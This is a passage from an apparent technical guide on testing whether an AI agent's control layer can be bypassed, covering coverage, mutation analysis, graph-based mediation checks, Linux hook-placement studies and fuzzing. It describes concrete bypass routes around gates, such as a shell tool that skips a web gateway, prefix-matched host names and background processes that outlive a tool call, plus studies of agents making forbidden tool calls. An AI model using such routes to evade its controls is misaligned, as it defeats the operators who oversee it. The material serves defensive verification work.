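When the models had read the repaired code, those whose suites had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.861. The correlation was about the same for mutation scores (the share of mutants a suite detects), at 0.863, but weaker for statement coverage, at 0.617. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of tests made little difference. The correlation for branch coverage stayed near 0.86 with five or ten tests per suite, but with three it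 was 0.68. They suggest this is because each of their suites was written for a single method, so its size reflected what that method needed, whereas the earlier study drew tests at random from a whole project.

These figures rest on only 13 points, one for each setting. They also describe differences between models. Among suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help someone choose a model to write the tests, but it was of little use for comparing that model's suites.

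When the models had read the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every analysis Zhao and colleagues ran. One of their examples shows why. A method was supposed to report whether two pieces of text had the same contents, but the buggy version reported a difference if the program stored them in different formats. Given the repaired method, a model wrote a test that passes only if "abc" in one format equals "abc" in another, but given the buggy method, it wrote a test that passes only if they differ. The second test adds to the coverage because it runs the faulty line, and it passes because of the fault.

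Mutation scores were no substitute for code coverage, because calculating one requires a test suite that passes on the original program. If that program has a bug, the tester would first have to discard every test that exposed it.

A claim that a control layer has no bypass paths resembles the second case, because the claim is about whether the existing code is faulty. Suppose a developer asks a model to write tests for a gateway that contains the rule "A or B". The model may well infer that the gateway should allow large, unapproved requests to listed hosts, and write tests that expect this. These tests would all pass, and they could cover all of the code. The first case is closer to what happens later, when developers have other reasons to trust a version of the gateway and want to know whether a change breaks it.

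The study's limits could matter here. It covers one programming language and one way of prompting, and its models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, which may be better at noticing when code doesn't do what its author intended. It also didn't examine test suites that a model writes from a description of what the program should do, without seeing the code. For the gateway, that description would be the three-part rule in words, which would give the model a reason to try a large, unapproved request to a listed host even if the code had no size check.

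### What low coverage shows

Low coverage supports a firmer conclusion than high coverage. If a line never ran, no test checked it, no matter how good the oracle is or who wrote the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes have doubts about coverage as a target, but they recommend using it to find the parts of a program that need more testing.

Suppose the gateway's suite has 97% statement coverage, and the missing 3% is the code that runs when the gateway can't read its list of hosts after a restart. That code might refuse every unapproved request until the list is back, or it might let them all through. The passing tests are no evidence either way. The 97% figure makes the gap look negligible, but a line-by-line coverage report shows where it is. A tester can then make the list unreadable and see what the gateway does.

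A line that the tests never execute may be correct, or it may be unreachable code left over from an earlier version. But until someone tests it or shows that it can't run, the claim that nothing gets past the gate covers untested code.

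## What does mutation analysis reveal about a test suite?

Coverage shows which lines the tests ran, but not whether any test would have failed if one of those lines had been wrong. To measure this, a mutation analysis tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with its own small fault, and runs the test suite on every one. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if every test passes. The tester then looks for the reason each surviving mutant was missed.

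The tool follows fixed recipes called mutation operators. A typical operator replaces "and" with "or", changes a number or deletes a statement. Some of the resulting mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input, so no test could kill them. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent).

If a tool makes 60 mutants, 10 of which are equivalent, and the suite kills 45, the score is 45/50, or 90%. Unlike coverage, the score depends on the oracles as well as the inputs, because a suite without expected answers could kill only mutants that crash.

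Surviving mutants are often more useful than the mutation score, because each one is a specific change to the program that the suite did not detect. The tester can write a test that catches it, or work out that the mutant is equivalent to the original program.

### Eight faulty gateways

The gateway should allow a request if it is approved (A), or if it goes to a listed host (B) and is at most 1,000 bytes (C). The table shows the results of running two test suites from the discussion of coverage on eight mutants of this rule. The first suite has the two tests that reached full statement and decision coverage: a small, approved request to a listed host and a small, unapproved request to an unlisted one. The second has the four MC/DC tests, in which the small requests are 500 bytes and the large one is 5,000.

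| Mutant | Resulting rule | Error | Two tests | Four MC/DC tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop A | B and C | refuses too much | survives | killed |
| Drop B | A or C | allows too much | killed | killed |
| Drop C | A or B | allows too much | survives | killed |
| Outer "or" becomes "and" | A and B and C | refuses too much | survives | killed |
| Inner "and" becomes "or" | A or B or C | allows too much | killed | killed |
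| "At most" becomes "less than" | A or (B and under 1,000 bytes) | refuses too much | survives | survives |
| Always allow | no conditions | allows too much | killed | killed |
| Always refuse | no conditions | refuses too much | killed | killed |

The two-test suite kills only four of the eight mutants, despite its full coverage, and the MC/DC suite kills seven. The remaining mutant differs from the original only when an unapproved request of exactly 1,000 bytes goes to a listed host. The original allows that request and the mutant refuses it. With that request added as a fifth test, the MC/DC suite kills all eight.

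The score gives all eight mutants equal weight, but only the four that allow too much would open a bypass path. The two-test suite kills three of those four and misses "drop C", the faulty rule "A or B" that ignores size. The mutant that needed a fifth test is less serious because it only refuses a request that the rules permit. A developer who wants evidence about bypass paths could therefore report a separate score for the mutants that allow too much.

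The score also depends on the choice of mutation operators. Suppose the tool made a ninth mutant, the rule "A or (B equals C)", which passes all four MC/DC tests. The fifth test doesn't kill it either, so the score would drop from 100% to 89% without any change to the gateway or its tests.

### Mutants that no test can kill

If an operator changes "at most 1,000 bytes" to "less than 1,001 bytes", the gateway behaves as before, because sizes are whole numbers. A person can easily see that this mutant is equivalent, but equivalence is harder to recognize when the reason lies elsewhere in the program. For example, dropping C would have no effect if an earlier step already rejected every unapproved request over 1,000 bytes, and a tester might have to read a lot of code to find that step.

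A tester who counts equivalent mutants as survivors gets a score that is too low. In a control layer, wrongly dismissing a survivor as equivalent is more dangerous, because the score is then too high and the tester overlooks a real gap in the suite.

No algorithm can identify equivalent mutants in general. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) give a short argument for this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Suppose an automatic method could always produce tests that kill every mutant except the equivalent ones. A mutant would then be equivalent exactly when it gave the same results as the original program on all of those tests. The method could therefore decide whether two programs always give the same results, which is impossible for programs in general.

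The problem remains even when the two programs are almost identical. Budd and colleagues consider a rule that requires one condition and a mutant that also requires a second. The rule and the mutant agree only if the first condition always implies the second. Since a condition can be any computation, for some pairs of conditions no algorithm can determine whether the first implies the second.

Equivalence is easy to check for some simple programs. The gateway's decision function has only eight possible combinations of A, B and C, so a tool can compare the mutant's output with the original's for each one.

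### Why small faults might be enough

Real faults are often larger than a single changed operator, so mutation analysis relies on two assumptions to draw conclusions about them. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect, described in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), is that tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective at uncovering much more complex ones.

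Budd and colleagues explain how a tester could use the first assumption to argue that a program is correct. The tester needs a suite that the program passes and that kills every neighbouring program that behaves differently. Under the assumption, if the original program were wrong, one of its neighbours would be correct. That neighbour would behave differently, so the two would give different results on at least one test. The neighbour's result would be right, so the original would have failed that test. But the original passed every test, so it must be correct.

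There may be far too many neighbours to check. The coupling effect lets the tester kill only the mutants with a single change and assume that the same tests would kill the rest.

This assumption has been proved for some restricted kinds of program. Budd and colleagues proved it for certain decision tables. Each column of such a table lists a combination of answers (yes, no or "don't care") and the actions that follow from it, and each mutant changes one "don't care" to yes or no. A suite that exercises every column and kills every such mutant also detects any other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. The proof requires each column to lead to its own set of actions. Without that requirement, the result can fail. Budd and colleagues give two tables with four conditions each that behave differently, and eight tests that kill every mutant of the first table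 but don't distinguish it from the second.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gateway, which has only two actions, allow and refuse, and reaches each in several ways. The coupling effect can fail there, since the faulty rule "A or (B equals C)" passes five tests that together kill all eight mutants in the table.

### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether the coupling effect holds for real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they assembled pairs of test suites that differed only by one new or strengthened test, which exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled if this test killed at least one mutant that the rest of the suite had missed.

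By this standard, 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants. The mutation score also reflected some improvements that coverage missed. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the test that exposed the fault did not increase statement coverage, but in 153 of those pairs it raised the mutation score. The difference was small, averaging two extra mutants.

Just and colleagues showed that a test that exposes a fault usually also kills an additional mutant. Another test might kill the same mutant without exposing the fault, so the 73% is not the share of real faults that a suite with a perfect mutation score would find.

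The other 27%, or 95 faults, matter more for a control layer. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional operators could have produced mutants coupled to 32 of them. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. Most of these were mistakes in the algorithm itself. Four were numerical errors such as overflows, the kind of fault that a 16-bit size record would cause in the gateway.

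Another four faults resembled an unmediated route on a small scale. In this type of fault, shared code performs a check, but a developer forgets to use it in one place and accesses the data directly. Other tests have already killed all the mutants of the shared code, so the test that reveals the missing check kills no new ones.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, applied Inozemtseva and Holmes's objection about suite size to mutation scores. They drew random test suites for the same five Java programs and for four C programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

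Chen and colleagues' objection to comparing random suites of equal size applies here too. Papadakis and colleagues also found a benefit that doesn't show in the correlations. Among suites of the same size, the tenth with the highest mutation scores were significantly more likely than the whole group to detect the fault in 138 of 231 cases for Java and 59 of 68 for C. The average gain in the chance of detection was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

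They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. Half of the real faults had at least one mutant that behaved almost identically, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like a given fault. Most of the mutants counted in a mutation score therefore have little to do with any particular fault. This is a reason to examine a control layer's surviving mutants one by one, and to be wary of treating a score of 90% as a 90% chance of catching a bypass.

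### Faults in the policy

Many control layers keep their rules in a separate policy file that the gate's code reads. Tests can run all of that code and still miss a mistake in the policy, but a tool can mutate the policy just as it mutates code. Martin and Xie (2007) did this for XACML, a standard language for access rules, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*. Their mutation operators make a rule apply to every request or to none, switch a rule between permitting and denying, or change how the software resolves conflicts between rules.

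Changing how a policy resolves conflicts between its rules can have drastic effects. In one of their examples, the first rule denies an action to certain users, a final rule permits everything else, and the first matching rule decides. If permission always took priority instead, the policy would deny nothing, because the final rule matches every request. The order in which Claude Code applies its deny, ask and allow rules is a similar design choice.

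Martin and Xie generated 50 random requests for each of 11 policies, then selected a smaller set with the same coverage. For one policy, two requests covered every rule, as did the full 50. But the 50 requests killed 32 of the 64 mutants, while the two killed only 20. On three of the policies, every set of requests they tried covered all the rules but killed only 31% to 52% of the mutants. These figures are somewhat too low, because Martin and Xie didn't remove equivalent mutants from the total.

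Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies*, worked out exactly which requests kill a given mutant. Their sample policy covers two departments, HR and IT, and one rule gives deputies access when they are on campus. Only a request from an on-campus deputy in one of those departments can kill a mutant that denies this access. If no request can meet the conditions for killing a mutant, the mutant is equivalent to the original policy. This analysis is feasible because a policy language is much simpler than a general programming language.

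Xu and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which MC/DC tests for policies killed between 97.7% and 100% of the mutants in one set of experiments, but as few as 50% for some other policies. MC/DC's score of seven out of eight for the gateway therefore does not predict how it would do on a different set of rules.

### A validated suite that missed half the faults

Mutation analysis can also check a suite that a developer offers as evidence for deploying a system. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tried this on software for chatting with AI agents in several sessions at once. The software, which is not a gate, uses messages, acknowledgements and periodic snapshots to rebuild the conversation the user sees. These inputs can arrive twice, late or out of order. Xu and Tao wrote a correct version of the software and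 eleven checks for it.

They first validated the suite in the usual way, by running it on a version they believed correct and on one with every kind of defect. The first passed all eleven checks, and the second failed eight. Then they made a mutant of the first version by removing only the mechanism that discards duplicate events. The mutant also passed all eleven checks, including the two meant to test for duplicates.

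This happened because the software handled duplicates in more than one way. The duplicates in those two checks carried a sequence number, and a separate mechanism rejected any event whose number was not new. Even if the duplicates had been applied, they would only have overwritten an existing message with the same content. The same thing could happen in a control layer with two checks on one route. If both the gateway and a network filter refuse unlisted hosts, the absence of traffic in a test doesn't show that the gateway's check works.

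Xu and Tao added a twelfth check to close this gap. They then froze the suite and recorded its hash so that any later change could be detected. After that, they obtained ten new mutants from a critical reader who knew the system's description and the titles of the checks but had not seen the test inputs. The suite killed five of the ten.

To find out why the others survived, Xu and Tao compared each one with the correct version at every step of every test.

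| Fault in the surviving mutant | What the tests lacked |
|---|---|
| Treats session names that differ only in capital letters as the same | Two names that differ only in capital letters |
| Lets an update with an equal version number overwrite a final status | An outdated update with an equal number, not a lower one |
| Lets an acknowledgement overwrite a more detailed status | An acknowledgement that arrives after the event it acknowledges |
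| Discards duplicates of messages but not of other events | A duplicate of another kind of event |
| Remembers only one event when looking for duplicates | A duplicate that arrives after a different event |

The tests never activated the first three faults. The altered code ran but computed the same result as the original on every test input, so even a perfect oracle could not have detected them. The first is the most serious for containment, because events meant for one session could end up in another.

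The last two faults did corrupt the software's internal record of past events. But the oracles checked only what was visible from outside, and none of the tests went on to make the error visible. A tester could detect both faults with new inputs or with an oracle that inspects the internal record.

Before writing new tests, Xu and Tao listed seven ways in which inputs can differ, identified five that the suite had not varied, and recorded which mutant's survival each gap should explain. They then added one test with new inputs for each gap and reused the existing oracles. The new tests killed all five surviving mutants. Each test killed the mutant they had predicted, and one also killed a second.

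The repaired suite killed all ten mutants, but Xu and Tao stress that this is not a fresh estimate of its quality, because they had worked out what to add by studying the same five survivors. Another reader might well find new mutants that survive. The original score of five out of ten doesn't estimate how many ordinary faults the suite would catch either, because the reader was trying to get past it. The software was also small and artificial. The procedure can still be used on a control layer by freezing the suite, having an outsider write the mutants, running the suite once and publishing that first score.

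The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of describing a suite by the categories of fault it checks for. One of the reader's mutants mishandled duplicates, but the only check that killed it was from a different category and tested whether messages arriving by different channels end up the same.

### Restrictions that disappear unnoticed

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the method to systems in which several AI agents share a job. Each system's definition lists the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the agents it can hand work to. In an airline's customer service system, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. The researchers mutated the definitions of ten systems, for instance by lifting a restriction or removing a handover. They ran 1,084 mutants, which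 took 29,601 agent runs. Because agents don't behave the same way every time, they used the majority result of three runs per test.

The researchers counted a mutant as killed if it changed which tools the agents used, which restricted calls they attempted or how they handed work over. Their most thorough suite killed 983 mutants by this measure. They also built three smaller suites to imitate common practice. One modelled on a developer's quick checks killed 71.7% of the 983, one that checked whether agents could do their tasks killed 56.0%, and a random selection of tests killed 48.8%.

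The suites did worse on the faults that matter most for containment. In 177 mutants, an agent could make a tool call that the original definition forbade. The suite of quick checks detected 55.9% of these, the task-based suite 50.3% and the random one 40.1%. Mutants that deleted a restriction were the hardest to detect, with scores between 19% and 28%. In this setup, deleting a restriction removed a safeguard but did not by itself let the agent use the tool.

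The three suites did badly on forbidden calls because they mostly gave the agents ordinary work, which rarely leads an agent to try a forbidden tool. They caught a lifted restriction only when an agent happened to make the newly allowed call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that with an ideal agent, which never tries a forbidden action unprompted, these suites would have detected none of the 177. A better-behaved agent would therefore make this kind of test suite worse at detecting a broken gate. The remedy is to add, for each forbidden combination of agent and tool, a test that pushes the agent towards making the call.

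The most thorough suite included such tests and killed every mutant in the main score, but that score counted only mutants that at least one of the suite's tests could kill. This rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants, some of which may have been real faults that no test detected. The other three suites were simplified stand-ins for what developers do, and all the runs used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems.

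### Faults that the original shares

A test kills a mutant when the mutant gives a different result from the original program. Mutation analysis therefore treats the current code as correct and measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in it. If the original has a fault, most of its mutants have the same fault, and the mutation score doesn't reveal it.

The gateway's original code has the faulty rule "A or B", which lacks a size check. A tool could make five mutants of this rule: drop A, drop B, change "or" to "and", always allow and always refuse. The three small requests that gave this gateway full MC/DC coverage would also kill all five, so the suite passes with a mutation score of 100% even though the size check is missing.

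In this case, the competent programmer hypothesis fails for the tool's set of operators. The correct rule is one condition away from "A or B", but none of the operators adds a condition, so the correct rule isn't among the mutants. Writing extra tests from the faulty code wouldn't help either. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that such tests tend to treat the fault as intended behaviour.

A high score is more useful as evidence about future changes. If the three-part rule is correct today and the suite kills all eight of its mutants, the suite will probably catch an accidental deletion of the size check next month. That protection is useful to developers who often update a control layer.

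Even a score of eight out of eight is no evidence about the agent's shell tool, because the tool's web requests don't go through the gateway. Mutation operators change existing code, and the shell's route has no check to remove. If the requests did go through the gateway, a tester could make a mutant that lets them skip it and see whether any test fails.

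## Can tests find a route that nobody listed?

Tests, coverage figures and mutants all start from the routes developers know about, so none of them revealed the shell tool. A test can reveal an unlisted route only if it happens to send an action along that route and its oracle observes the sink. A wrong check is easier to find because it lies on a route the tests already use, so a better choice of input would expose it.

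Scanning the code may not help either. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, found that rule-based scanners catch bugs with a recognisable pattern, such as a file path built from a user's input with no check that it stays inside a permitted folder. They are poor at detecting missing authorisation, because the faulty code looks like correct code unless an auditor supplies the intended policy. For example, code in the shell tool that sends a web request is ordinary, and it is a fault only because the operator wanted the three-part rule to apply to every request.

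### A gate that newer services never called

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes this problem in a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The bank required verified authorisation for anyone to read or change the data of a customer in a sensitive risk tier, such as a VIP. The agent's gate for deposit accounts ran on the server, followed a fixed rule and had passed its tests. It automatically covered a new VIP deposit account. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records, which shipped later, never called the gate.

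Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement. The requirement didn't mention any particular product, so the conversations covered all four kinds of record, and the tool logged every call the agent made. Tests written for the deposit gate would have kept passing.

On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the original agent broke the requirement 8% of the time. A sterner prompt reduced this to 6%, and a rule that applied to every kind of record reduced it to zero. The cases were synthetic, and Microsoft presents them as an illustration of the method rather than an estimate of how often such gaps occur.

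The repair also depends on an inventory. The part of the new rule that Microsoft publishes applies only to a list of reading tools, and it treats a record with no risk tier as "standard". If next year's service has a tool that nobody adds to the list, or records without that field, this rule would let its data through. The same 72 prompts would probably still show zero violations, because none of them would involve the new service.

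### Deleting the gates

Developers can look for missing gates without running any tests, by treating the control layer as a graph:

1. Draw a node for each entry (a point where the agent can start an action, such as a tool), each gate, each sink, and any other software that passes actions along.
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever an action can go directly between them.
3. Delete the gates, along with their arrows.
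4. Start at each entry and follow the remaining arrows, marking every node they lead to.

If this marks a sink, the arrows leading to it form an unmediated route. If it marks no sink, every path from an entry to a sink in the graph passes through at least one gate, because deleting the gates breaks exactly the paths that contain one.

The table applies this to the gateway. The network exit is the point where all traffic leaves the agent's machine.

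| Graph | Arrows | Arrows left without the gate | Can an entry reach the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tool forgotten | web tool → gateway → exit → network | exit → network | no |
| Shell tool included | the same, plus shell tool → exit | shell tool → exit → network | yes |
| Gate moved to the exit | web tool → exit gate → network; shell tool → exit gate → network | none | no |

The second graph shows a path that bypasses the control layer, which disproves the claim that no such path exists. Moving the gate to the network exit fixes the design, because requests from both tools then have to pass through the gate.

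The move also requires the developers to find a reliable way to match each request to its approval. A gate at the exit can detect where traffic is going and how much there is, but traffic doesn't normally show whether a person approved it. Until the developers can match requests to approvals, the gate can treat A as false and allow only small requests to listed hosts, which blocks some legitimate requests but doesn't open a bypass path.

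The search is fast because it doesn't list the paths. Ten stages with two alternatives each make 1,024 paths but only 20 nodes, and the search visits each node at most once. The result depends only on the arrows, so it holds for every input. But the search shows only that each path has a gate, not that the gate decides correctly. An exit gate with the faulty rule "A or B" would pass this check.

The first graph in the table also passes, although it describes the same unsafe system as the second. The only difference is that someone forgot to draw the shell tool in the first. The check establishes that every declared route has a gate. The claim about bypass paths concerns every route that exists, so it also needs the premise that all existing routes were declared. Studying the declared routes more closely can't establish that premise.

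Leaving a real connection out of the graph is therefore worse than drawing one that doesn't exist. An extra arrow can cause a false alarm, which someone will investigate, but a missing arrow can produce a pass that nobody has reason to question. Developers should draw a connection when they are unsure whether it exists.

Several recent tools for agents use a version of this method. *Agentproof* (2026) analyses the graph of steps in an agent's workflow and flags any path that reaches a sensitive tool without human approval. It can find such a path even if no test takes it, whereas a tool that monitors the running agent may miss it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) makes a no-bypass claim only where its graph includes every path by which the agent could produce the same effect. Its tests detected 11 bypasses, and it excluded the affected paths or interfaces from the claim. In *Cross-Interface Authorization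 for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) made 24 faulty versions of a design with 60 declared routes. Their check rejected all 24, but they say this does not establish that the inventory of routes matches the deployed system.

### Missing checks in Linux

Operating-system researchers faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when Linux developers were adding a framework called Linux Security Modules. It consists of hooks, points in the kernel (the core of the operating system) where a security module can allow or refuse an operation. Programs must use system calls to request services from the kernel, so the developers could have put all the checks at that boundary. They put the hooks deeper in the kernel, next to the operations themselves, partly to ensure that the kernel used the same object it had checked. But this left no single obvious place to check. Almost any kernel function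 might touch a file or a network connection, and the developers had placed the hooks by hand.

In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) looked for missing authorization hooks by analysing the source code without running it. They labelled each sensitive object, such as a file, "unchecked" where it first appeared in a function. A hook changed the label to "checked", and functions that operated on the object required the "checked" label. Their tool reported every chain of function calls that could carry an unchecked object to such a function. This is similar to deleting the gates and seeing what an action can still reach.

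The tool gave 524 warnings across four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only prepared a new object or counted how many users it had, and so needed no authorisation. Excluding those functions left 126 warnings.

One warning pointed to a fault that a user could exploit. When a program asks to lock a file, it identifies the file by a number. The kernel looked up the number and checked permission for that file, but then passed on the number instead of the file. A later function looked up the number again before setting the lock. If the program reassigned the number to another file between the two lookups, the kernel would check one file and lock the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary programs don't normally do this, so running them as tests would not have uncovered the fault.

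Their analysis also had gaps. It ignored global variables, which accounted for less than 2% of the sensitive objects, and could miss an unchecked object that the code had taken from inside a larger data structure. It also assumed that all access to sensitive data went through a chosen list of object types, and the researchers treated ways around those types as a separate problem. Their result, like the gateway's graph, therefore depended on an inventory.

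The same three researchers also developed a method that observes the running kernel. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, modified a compiler so that the kernel recorded its sensitive operations, and they logged the hooks that ran. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so if an authorisation hook ran for an operation in one situation but not in another, the difference was suspicious and someone examined the code.

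This exposed an old 16-bit system call that lacked the hook found in its modern version. The call changes the groups that a process belongs to, which affect what the process may access. Most of the old calls converted their values and then called the modern version, which ran its hook. This one took a list of values, which was awkward to convert, so it changed the groups itself. The standard programming library no longer offered the call, so tests made from ordinary programs would have been unlikely to use it. The researchers had to write a program in assembly language to demonstrate the problem.

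Edwards and colleagues also found that a program could, without the usual authorisation, change which process received notifications about a file. In another case, the kernel checked permission on each ordinary read, but not when a program read a file it had mapped into its memory, so the program could keep reading after losing permission. The Linux developers fixed the other anomalies but not this one. They decided instead that files needing a check on every read must not be mapped into memory.

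Observing a running kernel gives no information about code that doesn't run. One benchmark that Edwards and colleagues used ran only about 20% of the kernel's code, so they added other workloads and wrote further tests when something looked suspicious. Source-code analysis can examine paths that no test takes, but it produced hundreds of false alarms. The researchers considered the two methods complementary, and each found problems in code that skilled kernel programmers had written.

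### Making the inventory trustworthy

Refusing requests by default makes a forgotten route less dangerous. In Zhu and Wang's design, the control layer denies any request from an unregistered interface, even if the request otherwise looks valid. If developers forget to register a tool, it doesn't work, so they soon notice the mistake. But a control layer can refuse only the requests that reach it, and requests from the shell never reach the gateway.

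The same weakness affects designs in which developers wrap each tool in code that calls the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that if a developer forgets one wrapper, the action goes ahead silently. An automatic code checker can find some of these omissions, but it misses calls that the program assembles while running and calls inside other companies' software. The paper therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the check where possible, so that it also covers tools without a wrapper.

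Developers can also shorten the inventory by giving the agent only one exit. They might run all its tools in an isolated machine whose single network connection leads to the gate. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate. With this setup, the developers have to list the openings in the isolated machine instead of every program inside it.

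That list can still miss routes. A folder shared with another computer is an opening, and if a program on that computer runs files from the folder, the agent can act through that program. The isolation software may also have faults. If the agent can ask an outside service to fetch web pages, that service's traffic goes out by a different route.

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, shows that an inventory can go wrong even when the gate has a strong position. Son built an operating system with the gate inside its kernel, and first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through it. A test program rebuilt to list every path again found 59, of which 43 went through the gate. Ten of the others needed no check, because they only read harmless information or touched no protected resource. The remaining six, including calls for sending and receiving messages, reached protected resources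 without a check. Son withdrew the original claim and now claims complete mediation only for the functions available to sandboxed agents and for the registered tools.

Testers can also discover routes by comparing the gate's log with an independent record of what happened. For the gateway, they could record every connection that leaves the machine and look for a matching entry in the gateway's log. A connection with no entry reveals a route around the gateway, even if nobody had listed it.

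In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) applied this method to eight ways of arranging controls around an agent. They replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model and compared each control's decisions with events that a separate sensor recorded in the kernel. One arrangement combined the agent software's own permission checks with a gateway. This arrangement checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked.

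A control in the kernel can still miss some paths. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a kernel-level control could in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 kinds of path they identified, but the one they tested missed 8 of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it lacked hooks in the right places. They also identified five kinds of path that no arrangement outside the kernel would check, such as a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has finished.

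Their experiment used only 4 of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the analysis remains untested. The list of 15 came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may have omissions too. A kernel record can reveal a path that isn't on such a list, but only if something uses the path while the sensor is running. The record also shows file names and network addresses but not which tool or session was responsible, so tracing an unexplained connection may take some work.

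Testers are more likely to find unlisted routes if they switch off the gate. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends stopping it and checking that no other process can still carry out the protected operation. This is the practical equivalent of deleting the gate from the graph. With the gateway stopped, a web request from the shell would still arrive, showing the tester that another route exists. The paper also recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's real credentials. But if every attempt fails, the result covers only the routes that the testers tried, which might not include the scheduler that starts a job at midnight.

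Even an accurate inventory goes out of date. In the bank example, the gate had been adequate until the new services arrived. Zhu and Wang require developers to repeat the inventory check whenever a command, tool, gate or sink changes, and their system cancels any unused permission issued under the old inventory. The repeated check catches changes that go through the developers' release process, but it can miss changes made elsewhere, such as a new function that an outside company adds to a service the agent already uses. If the developers recheck only what has changed, they will also miss any route that was absent from the first inventory.

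## What does a fuzzing campaign with no findings show?

The tests in a suite usually cover only what their authors thought of. Fuzzing partly overcomes this limit by using a program, the fuzzer, to generate random inputs and run the software on each one. A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs a second for weeks. Developers of a control layer might report that a week-long fuzzing campaign found nothing. Such a campaign covers far more inputs than any handwritten suite, but still a negligible share of the possible ones, so its value depends on what the tester can infer about the rest.

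### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers use coverage to decide which inputs to build on. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the general procedure. For the gateway, it would look like this:

1. The tester supplies seeds, such as a few ordinary requests to listed hosts.
2. The fuzzer picks a request from its collection and alters it at random, for instance by changing a character or repeating a section.
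3. It runs the gateway on the altered request and records which branches of the code the request takes.
4. If the request reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it.
5. The fuzzer returns to step 2 and continues until it reaches its goal, such as a crash, or runs out of time.

A talk from Never Work in Theory (2023), a series on software research, shows how much a good seed, or starting input, helps a fuzzer. Suppose a program fails only on the input "bad!". Each of the four characters has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at once needs about four billion tries on average. A fuzzer that starts from "bad?" and changes one character at a time needs about 1,000, because each try has a one in four chance of picking the last character and a one in 256 chance of giving it the right value.

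Coverage lets the fuzzer build such a seed itself. If the program checks the characters one by one, an input with the right first letter reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and starts looking for the second letter. Four stages of about 1,000 tries each are then enough, if the fuzzer always works on its newest input.

This doesn't work if the program compares all four characters in a single step, because a partly correct guess reaches no new code. The gateway that stores sizes as a 16-bit number has a similar fault. The gateway goes wrong only when a request is larger than 65,535 bytes, but a request of 60,000 bytes takes the same branches as one of 2,000, so coverage doesn't steer the fuzzer towards the fault.

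### A wrongly allowed request does not crash

Fuzzers usually look for crashes, which are a convenient oracle because the tester doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input. Testers can also expose hidden errors by adding sanitizers, which insert extra checks into the program, as Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing*. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects when a program uses memory outside the area it is allowed to use.

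But a gate can fail at its job without crashing. For example, a fuzzer testing the gateway that compares only the beginning of a host name with its list might start from a small, unapproved request to "files.example" and add characters to produce "files.example.other.net". The gateway forwards the request and continues as normal. The request also takes the same branches as an ordinary request to a listed host, so the fuzzer discards it even though it bypasses the gateway's check.

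A fuzzer can trigger an attack without detecting it if nobody has added an analysis for that kind of vulnerability. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of privilege escalation, in which a user gains powers they shouldn't have.

One remedy is to write the control layer's rule as a check that crashes the program when something breaks it. For the gateway, the check would apply the three-part rule to every request that goes out to the network. The check must interpret each request independently, because if it relied on the gateway's interpretation, it would accept "files.example.other.net" too.

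Another remedy is differential testing, in which the tester gives the same requests to a second implementation and investigates every disagreement. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes this as highly effective when no specification is available, but notes that it gives no guarantee about the worst case. For instance, if two gateways disagree about a request of 1,001 bytes, the tester doesn't know whether they also disagree about one of a million bytes. The two implementations may also share a fault and so agree on the wrong answer, which could easily happen if both programmers used the same library to read host names.

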